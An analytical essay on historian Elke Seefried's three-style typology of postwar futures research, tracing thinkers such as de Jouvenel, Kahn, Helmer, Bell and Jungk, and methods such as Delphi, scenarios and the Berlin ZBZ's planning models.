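# Elke Seefried's typology of postwar futures research: three approaches to the future

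## The three styles and how Seefried arrived at them

The field of futures research took shape around 1960, when scholars in Western Europe and the United States set out to think about, forecast and help shape the medium- and long-term future. They included a French political thinker, a German atomic physicist, two men from an American military think tank and a German-Austrian historian who rejected atomic weapons. They disagreed about what anyone could know of the future and what that knowledge was for.

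The German historian Elke Seefried sorts these founders into three styles of thought. Thinkers in the normative-ontological style thought about the future as part of a whole view of the world and looked for a good order. Those in the empirical-positivist style made forecasts from what they could observe and measure, using trends, models, scenarios and expert surveys. Those in the critical-emancipatory style wanted to free people from constraining political and economic structures so that they could shape the future for themselves.

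The typology exists in three published versions. A short one appeared in an English-language article in 2013. Seefried developed it at book length in *Zukünfte* ("Futures", 2015), drawing on research she began in 2007. The English edition, *Shaping Tomorrow's World* (2024), revises and expands the book but keeps the three styles.

### From war planning to futures research

Many of the forecasting methods came out of military planning. During the Second World War, British and then American forces employed mathematicians and physicists to work out how to use weapons better. British teams, for instance, compared sinkings and found that varying the depth at which depth charges exploded raised the chance of a hit. The US Air Force wanted to keep such people after 1945. General Henry Arnold put 10 million dollars from its research budget into a unit at the Douglas aircraft company in California,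 which in 1948 became the RAND Corporation, a non-profit think tank with standing contracts from the Air Force and later from the Atomic Energy Commission. Seefried reports that US government spending on research and development rose from 1.3 billion dollars in 1951 to 15 billion in 1967.

RAND's staff soon moved from tactics to strategy. They called their approach systems analysis. They studied a problem as a set of interacting parts, often with a computer model, to compare possible decisions. They looked further ahead than wartime analysts had, and they dealt with questions where the goal itself was in doubt. The foundations of systems analysis included game theory, the mathematics of decisions among players whose aims conflict, and rational choice theory, which assumes that people pursue their own advantage consistently, so that an analyst can predict what they will do.

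The third foundation, and for Seefried the most important, was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Its best-known founder, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, had spent part of the war working on a device to predict the path of enemy aircraft so that gunners could aim ahead of them. Wiener came to think that living things, machines and societies all steer themselves in much the same way, through feedback, in which a system uses information about the result of one action to correct the next. A thermostat controls heat this way. If a government could steer an economy or a city like this, planners would not need a perfect forecast at the outset, because they could adjust the plan as results came in.

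Seefried argues that futures research grew out of an exchange of European and American ideas, and was not an American military product that Europeans imported. In her account, the think tanks supplied methods, but their members began to speak of futures research as a separate undertaking only after those ideas had mixed, around 1960. Most of this exchange took place through two organisations. The Congress for Cultural Freedom, which anti-communist intellectuals founded in Berlin in 1950, brought together liberals and disillusioned leftists from both sides of the Atlantic. The Ford Foundation, an American charity that had also helped to set up RAND, paid for much of the Congress's work; so did the CIA, as the public learned in the 1960s.

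Since the war, French governments had drawn up five-year plans that gave the economy a direction without binding private firms. From 1955 the philosopher Gaston Berger, a senior official in the education ministry, had been developing what he called "prospective", a way of looking some fifteen years ahead that combined statistics with reflection on human aims. But the link to American money came through Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French writer on politics and economics. In 1958, at a Congress seminar on Rhodes about the new democracies of Asia, he said that social scientists who wanted to judge where rich and poor countries were heading would have to study the future. Waldemar Nielsen of the Ford Foundation heard him. Because of the Cold War, the foundation wanted to know whether the new states would lean towards Western democracy or towards socialism, and it went on to finance de Jouvenel's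 international network, Futuribles.

Institutions then multiplied quickly. Futuribles opened in Paris and Geneva in 1961, with a journal of the same name. The American Commission on the Year 2000 followed in 1964, by Seefried's dating. The Centre Berlin for Futures Research (ZBZ) opened in 1968, the year the Anglo-American journal *Futures* and a West German counterpart first appeared. Several RAND men left to start their own institutes. International networks also formed, including Mankind 2000, the Club of Rome and, in 1973, the World Future Studies Federation. Around 1970, publishers brought out 80 to 120 books a year on the subject in English alone.

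### What the founders agreed on

Seefried finds that all the founders shared three convictions. The first was that scientific, technical and social change was accelerating, above all in aerospace, nuclear energy and data processing, so that knowledge of the past helped less and less with future problems. The second was that science now had the means to cope with this change, chiefly the computer and cybernetics. The third was that many futures were possible, and that people could choose among them and work towards the one they wanted.

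The first two convictions are in tension, because if the past is a poor guide to the future, a model built from past data should be too. Cybernetics seemed to resolve this, since a plan with feedback can start from a wrong forecast and still improve. This helps explain why so many of the founders, including some who distrusted technology, were interested in cybernetics.

The third conviction is why researchers in the field speak of "futures" in the plural. De Jouvenel combined "future" and "possible" into *futuribles*, his word for the futures that now seem able to follow from the present. Olaf Helmer, a German-born mathematician at RAND, wrote in 1967 of "a multitude of possible futures, with associated probabilities that can be estimated". The belief in many possible futures also let Western scholars favour planning while setting themselves apart politically from Marxists, who believed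 that history had a known direction.

This last idea was shared across the styles. Both of Seefried's books open with Helmer's statement, followed by a very similar one from the ZBZ's founding brochure of 1968, about the wealth of possible futures and the ways of shaping them. The ZBZ, an institute of systems analysts, is her main institutional example of the empirical-positivist style. Yet in a note to the English edition, Seefried credits the brochure passage to an essay by Robert Jungk, the historian who opposed atomic weapons and whom she places in the critical-emancipatory style. The founders agreed that many futures were possible but disagreed about who should choose among them and on the basis of what kind of knowledge.

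### Thought styles, a field and the archives

Seefried describes that division with a term from Ludwik Fleck, an immunologist who wrote in the 1930s about how scientific facts come into being. Fleck argued that researchers' training and surroundings always direct what they notice and how they make sense of it, and he called this "directed perception" a thought style (*Denkstil*). Seefried applies the idea biographically, asking how each founder's disciplines, experiences, politics and picture of a good society shaped his notion of futures research. In 2015 she also calls the three styles "ways into" the field. In 2024 she writes of styles "of thought and action" and uses "approach" as a synonym.

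For Fleck, a thought style belongs to a thought collective, a group of people who exchange ideas. Seefried departs from him by grouping people according to their idea of knowledge, so her styles need not match the groups who exchanged ideas. For example, the most prominent early transatlantic contacts she traced in the Ford Foundation's archive were between de Jouvenel and the American sociologist Daniel Bell, and she assigns the two men to different styles.

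Seefried takes the idea of a scientific field from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In such a field, groups compete for prestige and money as well as for truth. This competition would explain why Jungk and a systems engineer might quarrel, which a typology of their different ways of thinking cannot do by itself. Both might want the same grants, the same institutes and the right to define what futures research is. Seefried also uses Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which a community replaces one shared framework, or paradigm, with another, to ask whether the founders shared a framework despite their differences.

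Seefried admits that applying these theories is awkward because some of the sociologists who developed them had themselves worked in or near futures research. Peter Weingart, whose work on science and politics she uses, belonged to a West German futures society in the early 1970s that she also studies.

Seefried had better archival evidence for the Europeans than for the Americans. For the 2015 book she read the private papers of de Jouvenel in Paris, Jungk in Salzburg, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in the archive of the Max Planck Society and the engineer Karl Steinbuch in Karlsruhe. She found files of the ZBZ in the cellar of a successor institute in Berlin, and ministry records in Koblenz let her follow some advisory projects almost step by step. Between 2009 and 2012 she also interviewed participants and de Jouvenel's son Hugues. For the English edition she added the papers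 of the political scientist Ossip Flechtheim. On the American side, only a small part of Bell's papers was open, and nearly all of that was teaching material. She could not trace any of Helmer's papers, and historians have only limited access to RAND's records. Her placement of these men in the typology therefore has to rely on what they published, and a paper on method tends to make its author look more like a pure methodologist than private letters might.

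Seefried deliberately does not ask whether the forecasts came true. She argues that people react to forecasts and can change the outcome. A warning of shortage may cause governments to prevent the shortage, and a forecast of growth may encourage the investment that produces it. Counting how many forecasts came true would therefore teach us little about the past. She also wants distance from the histories that futurists wrote of their own field, so she treats them as sources rather than building on them.

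Her reason fits predictions of war or exhausted resources, which forecasters often published in the hope of being wrong. It fits less well with a 1964 RAND panel's forecast of mines on the Moon by 2000, since no one thinks the forecast itself prevented them. But the decision suits her purpose, because the typology sorts people by how they thought about the future, and a bad forecast would not change which style they belong to.

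### Where the labels come from

The futurists did not use these names for themselves. De Jouvenel spoke of an art of conjecture, and Weizsäcker coined a Greek word, "Mellontik", for the study of what is to come. In the 2015 introduction, Seefried says that the three styles follow basic forms of scientific knowledge. In a single note, she refers to a 1993 essay on method in political theory by the political scientist Kurt Lenk, which contains "similar categories" for schools of political science.

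Seefried's typology closely resembles one that German textbooks have long used, which divides political theories into normative-ontological, empirical-analytical and critical-dialectical ones. Her first label is identical to the first of these. This explains her use of the word "ontological", which puzzles English readers. It refers to what exists and its nature, and a normative-ontological theorist believes that reflecting on the nature of human beings and their world can show what a good order would be.

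In the 1960s the philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished technical, practical and emancipatory interests that guide the search for knowledge. The third sounds much like Seefried's third style, but she does not mention Habermas in her note. She documents a connection to political science instead.

Seefried's scheme uses categories for schools of political theory, so it is most reliable for people who wrote political theory, as de Jouvenel and Flechtheim did. An engineer who builds a simulation may never say what he takes knowledge to be, and the historian then has to infer his style from his methods. This could lead to people being classed as "empirical-positivist" mainly because they used a computer.

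### Who stands where

The cast changes somewhat from one version to the next.

| Style | 2013 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative-ontological | Bertrand de Jouvenel, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker | de Jouvenel, Weizsäcker | de Jouvenel, Weizsäcker (style now called "normative") |
| Empirical-positivist | Herman Kahn; Heinz Hermann Koelle and the ZBZ | Daniel Bell, Olaf Helmer, Kahn, Karl Steinbuch | Bell, Helmer, Kahn, Steinbuch |
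| Critical-emancipatory | Robert Jungk, Ossip Flechtheim, Johan Galtung | Flechtheim, Jungk | Jungk, Flechtheim |

The columns for 2015 and 2024 follow the headings in each book's chapter on the founders. Kahn was a physicist and nuclear strategist at RAND, Koelle an aerospace engineer who ran the ZBZ, and Galtung a Norwegian pioneer of peace research. Koelle probably appears in the 2013 article because it dealt with advice to the West German government, and the ZBZ gave a good deal of it. In the books, Seefried places the ZBZ among the institutions instead. Galtung is no longer in the headings, but in her English introduction Seefried still lists him with Jungk and Flechtheim among the key figures.

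Bell's position in the typology looks the least settled. The 2013 article presents him as an intellectual founder of the American field but does not assign him a style. In *Shaping Tomorrow's World* (2024), Seefried lists him first in her heading for the empirical group, but she omits him when naming the group's representatives in the introduction.

Changing "normative-ontological" to "normative" doesn't put any thinker in a different style, and it spares English readers a technical term, but it makes the label vaguer. Jungk and Flechtheim also had strong views about what the future ought to be, so "normative" would fit them too. The longer name described what set de Jouvenel and Weizsäcker apart, their attempt to derive a good future from a view of the world as a whole.

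## Evidence from writings and careers: what each futurist thought could be known

If Seefried is right about thought styles, a futurist's life and training should help explain how he answered three questions: whether anyone can know the future, who is qualified to study it, and what the study is for.

### Normative-ontological: foresight as an art

De Jouvenel argued that people can only conjecture about the future, not know it, because what happens depends on decisions people make in the present. He put this view into the title of his main book, *The Art of Conjecture* (1964), which takes its name from *Ars conjectandi*, the treatise on probability by the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli. He thought the French philosopher Auguste Comte had been right to search the past for clues, but wrong to think one could predict human conduct as a physicist predicts the behaviour of matter.

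He understood the mathematics he was criticising. He had studied under Émile Borel, a pioneer of probability theory, and in 1962 he toured American research centres and talked to strategists at RAND. He accepted economic models for short-term forecasts, but objected that over longer periods modellers have to guess the variables that enter from outside the model. He also thought that every model leaves things out, and that one cannot break a human being down into the elements of a system. He complained that too many social scientists treated formulas as magic recipes.

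He still thought conjecture was worthwhile, because people could no longer rely on custom to guide their actions and a government that waits for a problem to become urgent has few choices left. In his view, the forecaster should first work out which futures are possible and estimate which causes are likely to combine, then look for ways to make the probable future more like the desirable one.

De Jouvenel wanted a "surmising forum" where experts from many fields, led by the social sciences, would pool their forecasts. The forum would advise the government, but he cared most about its effect on the public. Seefried connects this concern with his opposition to de Gaulle's 1958 constitution, which strengthened the president at parliament's expense. A public forum would give parliament and citizens information of their own.

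De Jouvenel's concern with political order also grew out of his time in a party with fascist leanings. A reforming liberal in the 1920s, he lost faith in parliaments during the Depression and in 1936 joined the Parti Populaire Français, where he rose to the politburo. He left after visiting Prague during the Sudeten crisis of 1938, and joined the Resistance in 1942. In exile in Geneva he returned to liberalism, and in the books that followed he looked for a good balance between authority and freedom. In the 1950s he asked economists to count mothers' unpaid work in the national accounts, and to count air pollution as a loss. He wanted to settle what growth was for rather than predict how much of it there would be. Seefried calls his style normative and ontological mainly because his interest in the future grew out of the question of what a good life is.

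Weizsäcker reached similar conclusions from physics. He worked on the German uranium project from 1939 to 1942 and drew up a patent for a plutonium bomb. After Hiroshima he maintained that the German physicists had not wanted to build the weapon, a claim Seefried regards as self-protective. But in her account he did learn from Hiroshima and from thinking about his own work under the Nazis, so his later talk of responsibility was not mere cover. In 1957 he helped to draft the Göttingen Declaration, in which eighteen professors refused to take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. The same year he gave up his post in physics for a chair in philosophy.

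With a circle of liberal Protestant friends, Weizsäcker argued that scientists had created the modern technical world and so had to study its consequences and limit the use of their power according to what they found. His 1963 idea of "world domestic policy" follows from this. He did not believe the nuclear stalemate was stable, and thought humanity would survive in the long run only under a federal authority that held all the weapons. Relations between states would then resemble the internal politics of one country.

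Weizsäcker was nearly as strict as de Jouvenel about what could be known of the future. He thought an astronomer can predict an eclipse from natural laws, but elsewhere we can only estimate probabilities. He also thought we can check a claim only against what has already happened, so there can be no empirical science of the future. He disliked the word "futurology". He took his own term, "Mellontik", from the Greek for "I am about to", because he wanted only to judge where present tendencies lead.

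De Jouvenel and Weizsäcker therefore called foresight an art. They meant that it was not a science and that it depended on the skill of the person who practised it, a usage Seefried traces to Aristotle. This gave them an elitist view of who was qualified to practise it. Both were philosophically trained and widely read, and she finds repeated hints that each thought himself rather well suited to the job.

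### Empirical-positivist: from measurement to forecast

Nobody can observe the future, which is a problem for forecasting based on observation and measurement. Of the four men Seefried places in this style, Steinbuch worried least about this problem.

Steinbuch was a physicist who had run industrial laboratories, automated the ordering system of the mail-order firm Quelle and coined the German word for computer science, *Informatik*. From 1958 he held a chair at Karlsruhe, where he worked on machines that could learn. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that no rational method can predict the course of history, because nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Steinbuch called this "half right". He reasoned that technology would cause the largest future changes. He also thought it advanced steadily enough to forecast, because new technology takes years and a lot of money to develop.

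He counted work as futures research only if it used tested procedures and the methods of logic, above all mathematics. Experts would supply ideas and criticism, and large computers would do the decisive work of connecting the facts. He left out surveys of the general public because they took the researcher too far from scientific knowledge. He thought researchers should observe coming developments from a distance, without proclaiming goals.

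Steinbuch, however, had his own goals. He complained that West Germans held technology in "grotesque" contempt and had let the United States pull ahead, and he warned that countries which contributed too little to technical progress would lose their living standards and influence. He proposed a technological programme for the whole society. Schools and universities would give science and engineering more weight, citizens would use "information banks" over the telephone line, and teaching machines would partly replace elementary school teachers. A "cybernetic state" would run as rationally as possible in the service of human aims.

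Seefried points out that he did not run computer simulations himself and mostly extended single trends. By the mid-1960s he had lost touch with research, having missed the move from analogue to digital technology. In 1968 he began to call for public debate about desirable futures, which contradicted his demand for value-free observation. Seefried suspects he was courting the Social Democrats, then the party of reform. His case supports her method, since his career as an engineer explains his programme better than his rather thin theory of knowledge does.

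Kahn also came from physics. He joined RAND in 1947 and worked on bomber propulsion and simulation before turning to nuclear strategy. *Game Theory* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), written as part of a planned book on military planning in an uncertain world, deals with conflicts between players with different objectives. In another RAND memorandum, on systems analysis, Kahn and Mann said that many of their "preachy" and "hardheaded" remarks came from their experience in applied mathematics. This supports Seefried's link between training and style, because they drew the connection themselves.

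Kahn thought that a realistic war game could forecast at least parts of the future "quite accurately". He reasoned that geography, weapons and habit already limit what the players in a conflict can do, and that people tend to meet similar problems with similar solutions. His claim applied to cases where such limits more or less fix the outcome, so that a game exploring them can find it. He denied that a war game was an oracle, and he wanted games to include unlikely situations because some would matter enormously if they occurred.

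He had more confidence in the tools. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws random cases from a set of probabilities. Kahn joked that an experimenter who wanted a green-eyed pig with curly hair and six toes could produce one immediately, as long as its probability was not zero. This is true, but it shows only that the experimenter controls his model. Seefried finds that Kahn gave little thought to whether the model resembled the world.

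Kahn said of his work that "we did not choose this world; we just live in it". He took the Cold War as given and asked how the United States could win it. He even argued that losing 40 million Americans in a nuclear war, with the rest living in freedom, would be better than losing the Cold War. After he met Bell and the Futuribles circle in the 1960s, he spoke more of "alternative futures". In *The Year 2000* (1967), written with Anthony Wiener, he conceded that accurate long-range prediction was too difficult, though strong trends were easier to calculate than single events.

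Helmer took the problem of the unobservable future more seriously than either of them. He had studied mathematics and logic in Berlin under Hans Reichenbach, a leader of logical empiricism, a school that wanted philosophy to follow the natural sciences and accept only what could be logically derived from statements of observation. Helmer was Jewish, and Seefried recounts that he fled to Britain in 1934 and moved to the United States in 1937. He joined RAND in 1946.

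The logical empiricists held that explanation and prediction have the same structure: both deduce an event from general laws and the facts of the case, but prediction does so beforehand. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, Helmer and Rescher accepted this for the exact sciences but rejected it for most of the social sciences and for applied fields such as engineering and medicine (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher 1960; RAND catalogued Helmer under a double surname). In those fields, researchers have only "quasi-laws", looser generalisations that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

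They also require an explanation to be more credible than its denial, but a prediction only to be more credible than the comparable alternatives. Suppose a planner gives one outcome a 40 per cent chance and three others 20 per cent each. The first is the best prediction, even though it will probably not happen. By this lower standard, a forecaster can reasonably use an expert's judgement even when the expert cannot prove it.

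In *The Future as an Object of Research*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, Helmer's co-author, argued that extrapolation was a poor guide when science and technology were changing so fast, and that nobody had yet built adequate models of invention or social change. Experts, however, might still recognise a "nascent cause", something whose effects are only beginning and do not yet show in any trend line. Helmer's Delphi technique, a repeated survey of experts, was one way to draw out such judgements.

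This is a good argument for consulting experts, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. Rescher acknowledged several obstacles to prediction. People react to predictions, and a chance event such as an assassination can have disproportionately large effects. Fashions and values also change, and though we may be sure that a fashion will pass, we mostly don't know what will replace it. Helmer likewise conceded that the views of the team running a Delphi study had influenced its direction and results.

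Helmer thought the aim of all science was "the prediction and control of our environment". In *Social technology* (1965), he proposed that social scientists adopt model building, expert opinion and operations research (the mathematical study of decisions), and suggested applying them to urban renewal, education and long-range economic forecasting. A year later, impressed by de Jouvenel's idea of many possible futures, he replaced the term "social technology" with "futures research". He called it a branch of operations research concerned with plans, and did not claim that it was a full science.

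The abstract of *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, an article on Helmer's basic theses, contrasts his view of prediction and explanation with that of the positivists, so the label "positivist" fits him awkwardly. Seefried recognizes this and describes him as moving between a positivist idea of forecasting and an awareness of its limits. He still belongs in the group because he believed that one could turn intuition into objective data and wanted to control the result.

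Bell had even more reservations. The son of poor Jewish immigrants in New York, he took part in socialist debating circles and worked as a journalist before becoming a sociology professor. In 1962 he drafted his thesis of the post-industrial society, in which most people would work in services, and universities and research institutes would take the lead because knowledge had become the main resource. He trusted that scientific understanding of the future would improve, since "knowledge is cumulative". In a paper for Futuribles, "Twelve Modes of Prediction", he surveyed the available approaches, including Marxist "social physics", the search for underlying patterns of behaviour, trend extrapolation, computer simulation and scenarios.

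Yet Bell did not think anyone could foresee turning points, especially those that depend on one person's decision. He thought social scientists could study the slow change of large structures such as occupations and schooling. He chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, and its first report, *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), said its purpose was more to suggest "alternative futures" to choose among than to predict. He also asked what would happen to people without access to the new knowledge, and expected Black Americans to suffer most.

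Seefried argues that the post-industrial society was more a future Bell wanted than a forecast. He had announced it before he had a method to support it, and it gave intellectuals like himself a leading role. That sounds right, but it weakens the case for calling him an empiricist. His behaviourist training and interest in American forecasting techniques point towards the empirical-positivist style, but his stated purpose of widening the range of moral choice is close to de Jouvenel's.

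### Critical-emancipatory: knowledge for changing society

Seefried describes the third style as close to Critical Theory, the social philosophy of Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and their colleagues at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. They rejected the positivist picture of a neutral observer collecting facts. They argued that history has shaped both researchers and what they study, so scholars have to examine their own position in society along with their subject. They also thought that social science should help people free themselves from economic and political constraints of their own making. For futures research, this meant that anyone who merely extended present trends was taking present society for granted.

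Flechtheim joined the German Communist Party in 1927, attracted by Marx's claim to have found the laws of history, and left it around 1933. As a Jew and a member of a socialist resistance group, he had to flee, first to Geneva and then to New York, where he worked at Horkheimer's exiled institute in 1939. By then he had stopped believing that history guaranteed progress. Hiroshima affected him deeply, and in September 1945 he predicted that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight an atomic war in the later 1950s.

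That year he also proposed a new field, "futurology". He thought that if history no longer had a guaranteed end, someone had to investigate where it might go. He saw three possibilities: a world of freedom and equality, the collapse of civilisation, or, most likely, a slow and troubled movement towards a world state. He also needed a job, so he sent the article to many American college deans in the hope of a teaching post, with little success. He settled in West Berlin as a political scientist in 1952 and returned to the idea only in 1963 and 1964, through his contact with Jungk.

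Flechtheim was more willing than de Jouvenel or Weizsäcker to call the study of the future a science. In *Futurology*, an essay reprinted in an American anthology, Flechtheim (1972) maintained that systematic forecasting would be worthwhile even if it only revealed the inevitable. He objected to the word "art" because an artist expresses himself, while a scientist looks for what is generally true. But his was an unusual science, which by 1967 he had divided into forecasting, planning and a philosophy of the future. Seefried notes that he had little to say about the first two.

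Flechtheim's philosophy was political, and he wanted a humane socialism between capitalism and communism. To reconcile this with objectivity, he held that a futurologist must not distort the evidence when saying what is probable, but must say which future ought to come about when several are possible. This rule is workable if one can tell the probable from the merely possible, but his brief remarks on method don't explain how. In West Germany, as Seefried observes, "Futurologie" came to suggest left-wing and emancipatory ideas, while American journalists used "futurology" for forecasting.

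Jungk was a journalist with a doctorate in history. He came from a Berlin theatre family, joined a socialist pupils' league at school and fled Germany in 1933. After the war he reported from the United States, and his bestseller *Tomorrow Is Already Here* (1952) describes what he saw there, including the closed laboratory town of Los Alamos, punched-card systems for managing workers and a mechanised chicken farm in Iowa. He concluded, using RAND as one of his examples, that Americans wanted to conquer the future as they had once conquered land, and that their society was acquiring totalitarian features.

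By the early 1960s Jungk had come to see planning as a source of hope. He recalled a leukaemia patient in Hiroshima who told him that protesters always began too late. In Paris he discovered de Jouvenel, whose approach seemed to him more humane than that of the American think tanks. He now said that futures research tells people how things could be, rather than how they will be, while they can still intervene.

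Jungk thought everyone was potentially qualified to plan for the future. To keep debates about the future from becoming quarrels among experts, millions of people would have to learn to plan. He called the kind of person who would emerge a "homo novus", a new man with a wide view of knowledge who kept setting new goals. He took the idea partly from Karl Mannheim, a sociologist who had fled to London and argued there for a planned democracy. Seefried sees a danger in it, because Jungk did not say who would educate the planners or how much freedom individuals would keep. A programme for forming better human types could itself turn authoritarian, even though she defines this style by emancipation.

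Galtung came to futures research through peace research. His father had spent years in prison during the German occupation of Norway. After studying Gandhi's ideas and working with the sociologist Robert Merton in the United States, Galtung founded the International Peace Research Institute in Oslo in 1959. He criticised colleagues who only wanted to prevent war between states, since that left existing society unchanged. He thought conflict also had causes inside societies, and that peace in the full sense meant changing those. Weizsäcker was also a peace researcher, but he worked within the existing system of states, so an interest in peace does not by itself put a person in the critical group.

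Seefried draws the dividing line at the demand for participation, together with a rejection of capitalism and of parliamentary democracy in its existing form. Jungk, for example, took the idea of the surmising forum from de Jouvenel but wanted its experts to work with goals that came from the population.

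## Evidence from methods and projects: forecasts, models and workshops

Seefried regards three forecasting methods of the 1960s, the simulation model, the scenario and the Delphi technique, as essentially empirical-positivist. But futurists in the other styles used them too, so we can't identify a project's style from its method alone. We also need to know who took part, whom the results were for and which aims the researchers took for granted.

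### The Delphi technique

Helmer and his colleagues at RAND wanted to use expert judgement without the usual faults of committees. In a meeting, people may follow a persuasive speaker, or defend a view only because they have already stated it in public. In a Delphi study, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, sees a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus of opinion from the group.

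They first tried this for the Air Force in the early 1950s. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. According to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, four of them were economists, and their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968) reports that they answered five questionnaires about a week apart, and that the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from about 100 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Heise gives a narrower final range of 167 to 360. Although their estimates converged, the experts chose quite different targets, and only the steel industry was on everyone's list.

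Helmer and the engineer Theodore Gordon then used the technique to look up to fifty years ahead. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), they approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

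The science panel's forecast about personality drugs shows how the rounds worked. In the first round, panellists listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced these to 49 items, including drugs to control personality. In the second round, each panellist estimated how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each panellist gave an item an even chance of arriving. The median year for the personality drugs was 2050.

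Because the answers differed widely, Gordon and Helmer reworded the item for the third round to ask about non-narcotic drugs in widespread and accepted use. They also asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to give reasons. The median moved to 2000. Before the fourth round, they changed the wording again and told respondents the minority's argument that the drugs would take at least fifty years, because research had barely begun and society would resist them. The median then fell to 1983, and the middle half of the answers lay between 1980 and 2000.

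The panel's answer moved by 67 years, and in the last round it moved further away from the minority. Gordon and Helmer conceded that they could not tell how much of the change came from the new wording, and some panellists had also joined or left between rounds. The design was also a problem, because only people outside the majority's range had to defend their answers, and the easiest way to avoid that extra work was to move towards the middle.

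The population panel's median forecast for 2050 was 7 billion people, well below an extrapolation of past growth. The world passed 7 billion in 2011. The war panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war was 10 per cent within ten years and 25 per cent within twenty-five. Seefried mistakenly reports the 25 per cent as the share of respondents who expected such a war.

The war panel also rated 42 proposals for preventing war. It considered larger Western conventional forces and better protection for retaliatory weapons among the most desirable. It also rated an American-Soviet agreement to seek peace highly. It gave a lower rating to strengthening the United Nations towards a world government, which was closer to Weizsäcker's answer. The panel mostly looked for ways to make the Cold War safer, which supports Seefried's view that this style took the existing order as its starting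 point.

Gordon and Helmer argued that planners would rely on intuition about the distant future anyway, and that collecting intuitions systematically was better than guessing. They did not claim that their forecasts were reliable. Early tests of whether Delphi improved accuracy gave mixed results. Brown describes a RAND experiment with almanac questions, in which people who saw summaries of the group's answers agreed with one another more closely than a control group did but were no more accurate. In another experiment, graduate students forecast 16 economic series, and the Delphi groups did better than groups using ordinary methods.

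Gordon and Helmer especially thanked Bertrand de Jouvenel, one of their overseas respondents. He could take part without giving up his own view of forecasting, because a Delphi panellist only has to offer a conjecture and need not believe that the median answer is knowledge.

### Kahn's scenarios and war games

A scenario describes how events could unfold if key factors changed. The writer chooses these factors, varies them and follows the consequences step by step. The simplest scenario just extends a trend.

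At RAND, Kahn applied this to nuclear war. In the 1950s, NATO's doctrine was to answer any attack with massive nuclear retaliation. Kahn argued from game theory that Soviet leaders could see through this threat, since they would not expect Americans to put millions of lives at risk so readily. He also thought a nuclear war would move too fast for anyone to work out a new strategy once it had begun. He concluded that planners should think many possible wars through to the end in advance. Some of this work was quantitative. For example, he used Monte Carlo simulation to try different combinations of American bombers against Soviet defences.

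Seefried objects that simulation suits the natural sciences better than politics, because the laws of nature hold in every run, while political circumstances and individuals keep changing. Kahn's scenarios could show planners what they had overlooked, but he could not check his numbers, because there had been no war between two nuclear powers to compare them with.

### The Centre Berlin and the West German government

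The Centre Berlin for Futures Research wanted to bring such models into government. Koelle, who ran it, had worked at NASA. The Centre offered to model budgets, traffic, population and much else, because it believed the same computer methods would work for almost any subject.

For the state government of West Berlin, Koelle and seven colleagues designed BESI, the Berlin Simulation Model, as an early-warning system. They planned to divide the "condition" of the city into sectors and the sectors into components, and to choose indicators to measure each component. Politicians would set a target for each indicator, a date for reaching the target, and thresholds the indicator should not cross. They could get the targets by breaking the mayor's policy statement down into variables. The system would issue a warning whenever an indicator came close to a threshold, and would also simulate the effects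 of decisions the government was considering.

This applies the principle of the thermostat to a city, but a thermostat controls a single temperature that somebody has already chosen. Koelle thought that describing a city's condition thoroughly was mainly a matter of effort. He gave little thought to how to turn policy statements into numbers, although politicians often leave such statements vague because they have not agreed on what they want.

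The federal government was interested too. After Willy Brandt became chancellor in 1969, his chancellery minister, Horst Ehmke, built up a planning department. It was meant to coordinate all the ministries and eventually plan up to fifteen years ahead. Adolf Theis, an official in this department, also chaired a project group on reforming the government and its administration. After hearing Koelle speak, he called the Centre's work unique in West Germany, at least for the moment.

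In April 1971 the Centre received a commission called PLABUND (planning aid in the federal administration), worth two million marks, or two and a half million with the follow-up projects. Two parts dealt with energy and transport, where the ministries soon pushed the Centre towards databases and programming. The core project, EIPE (Experimental Integrating Planning and Decision-making System), was about the administration itself. The sociologist Helmut Klages and his team wanted to find out how information moved through a ministry, how much freedom officials had in preparing decisions, and how to bring their work closer to the minister's political aims. Two political scientists, a sociologist and an economist from the Centre spent three months as assistant officials in four ministries. The team planned to combine their observations with interviews, quantify the results and use them to design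 an information system.

Neither BESI nor EIPE succeeded. BESI never got past its pilot phase, because Theis's project group and the Berlin government withdrew their funding in 1972 and 1974. The officials EIPE studied resisted it. They complained that the researchers had no experience of administration and feared that measuring officials' freedom of action would be a first step towards reducing it. Most of the officials were lawyers, and the Centre's texts were full of cybernetic language that even Theis found hard to understand. His project group complained that the Centre took ideas from the government and turned them into "inflated ZBZ language". The group doubted that EIPE would be of any practical use and preferred a study by the consultants McKinsey, whose approach it considered pragmatic.

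The Centre replied that the administration was shutting out outside knowledge. It was partly right, because officials would hardly have welcomed a study of their own leeway, even one written in clear German. The Centre also faced political obstacles. The ministries feared losing influence to the chancellery, and by 1971 the government could not fund all its planned reforms. Ehmke had to move to another ministry in 1972, and the oil crisis followed a year later.

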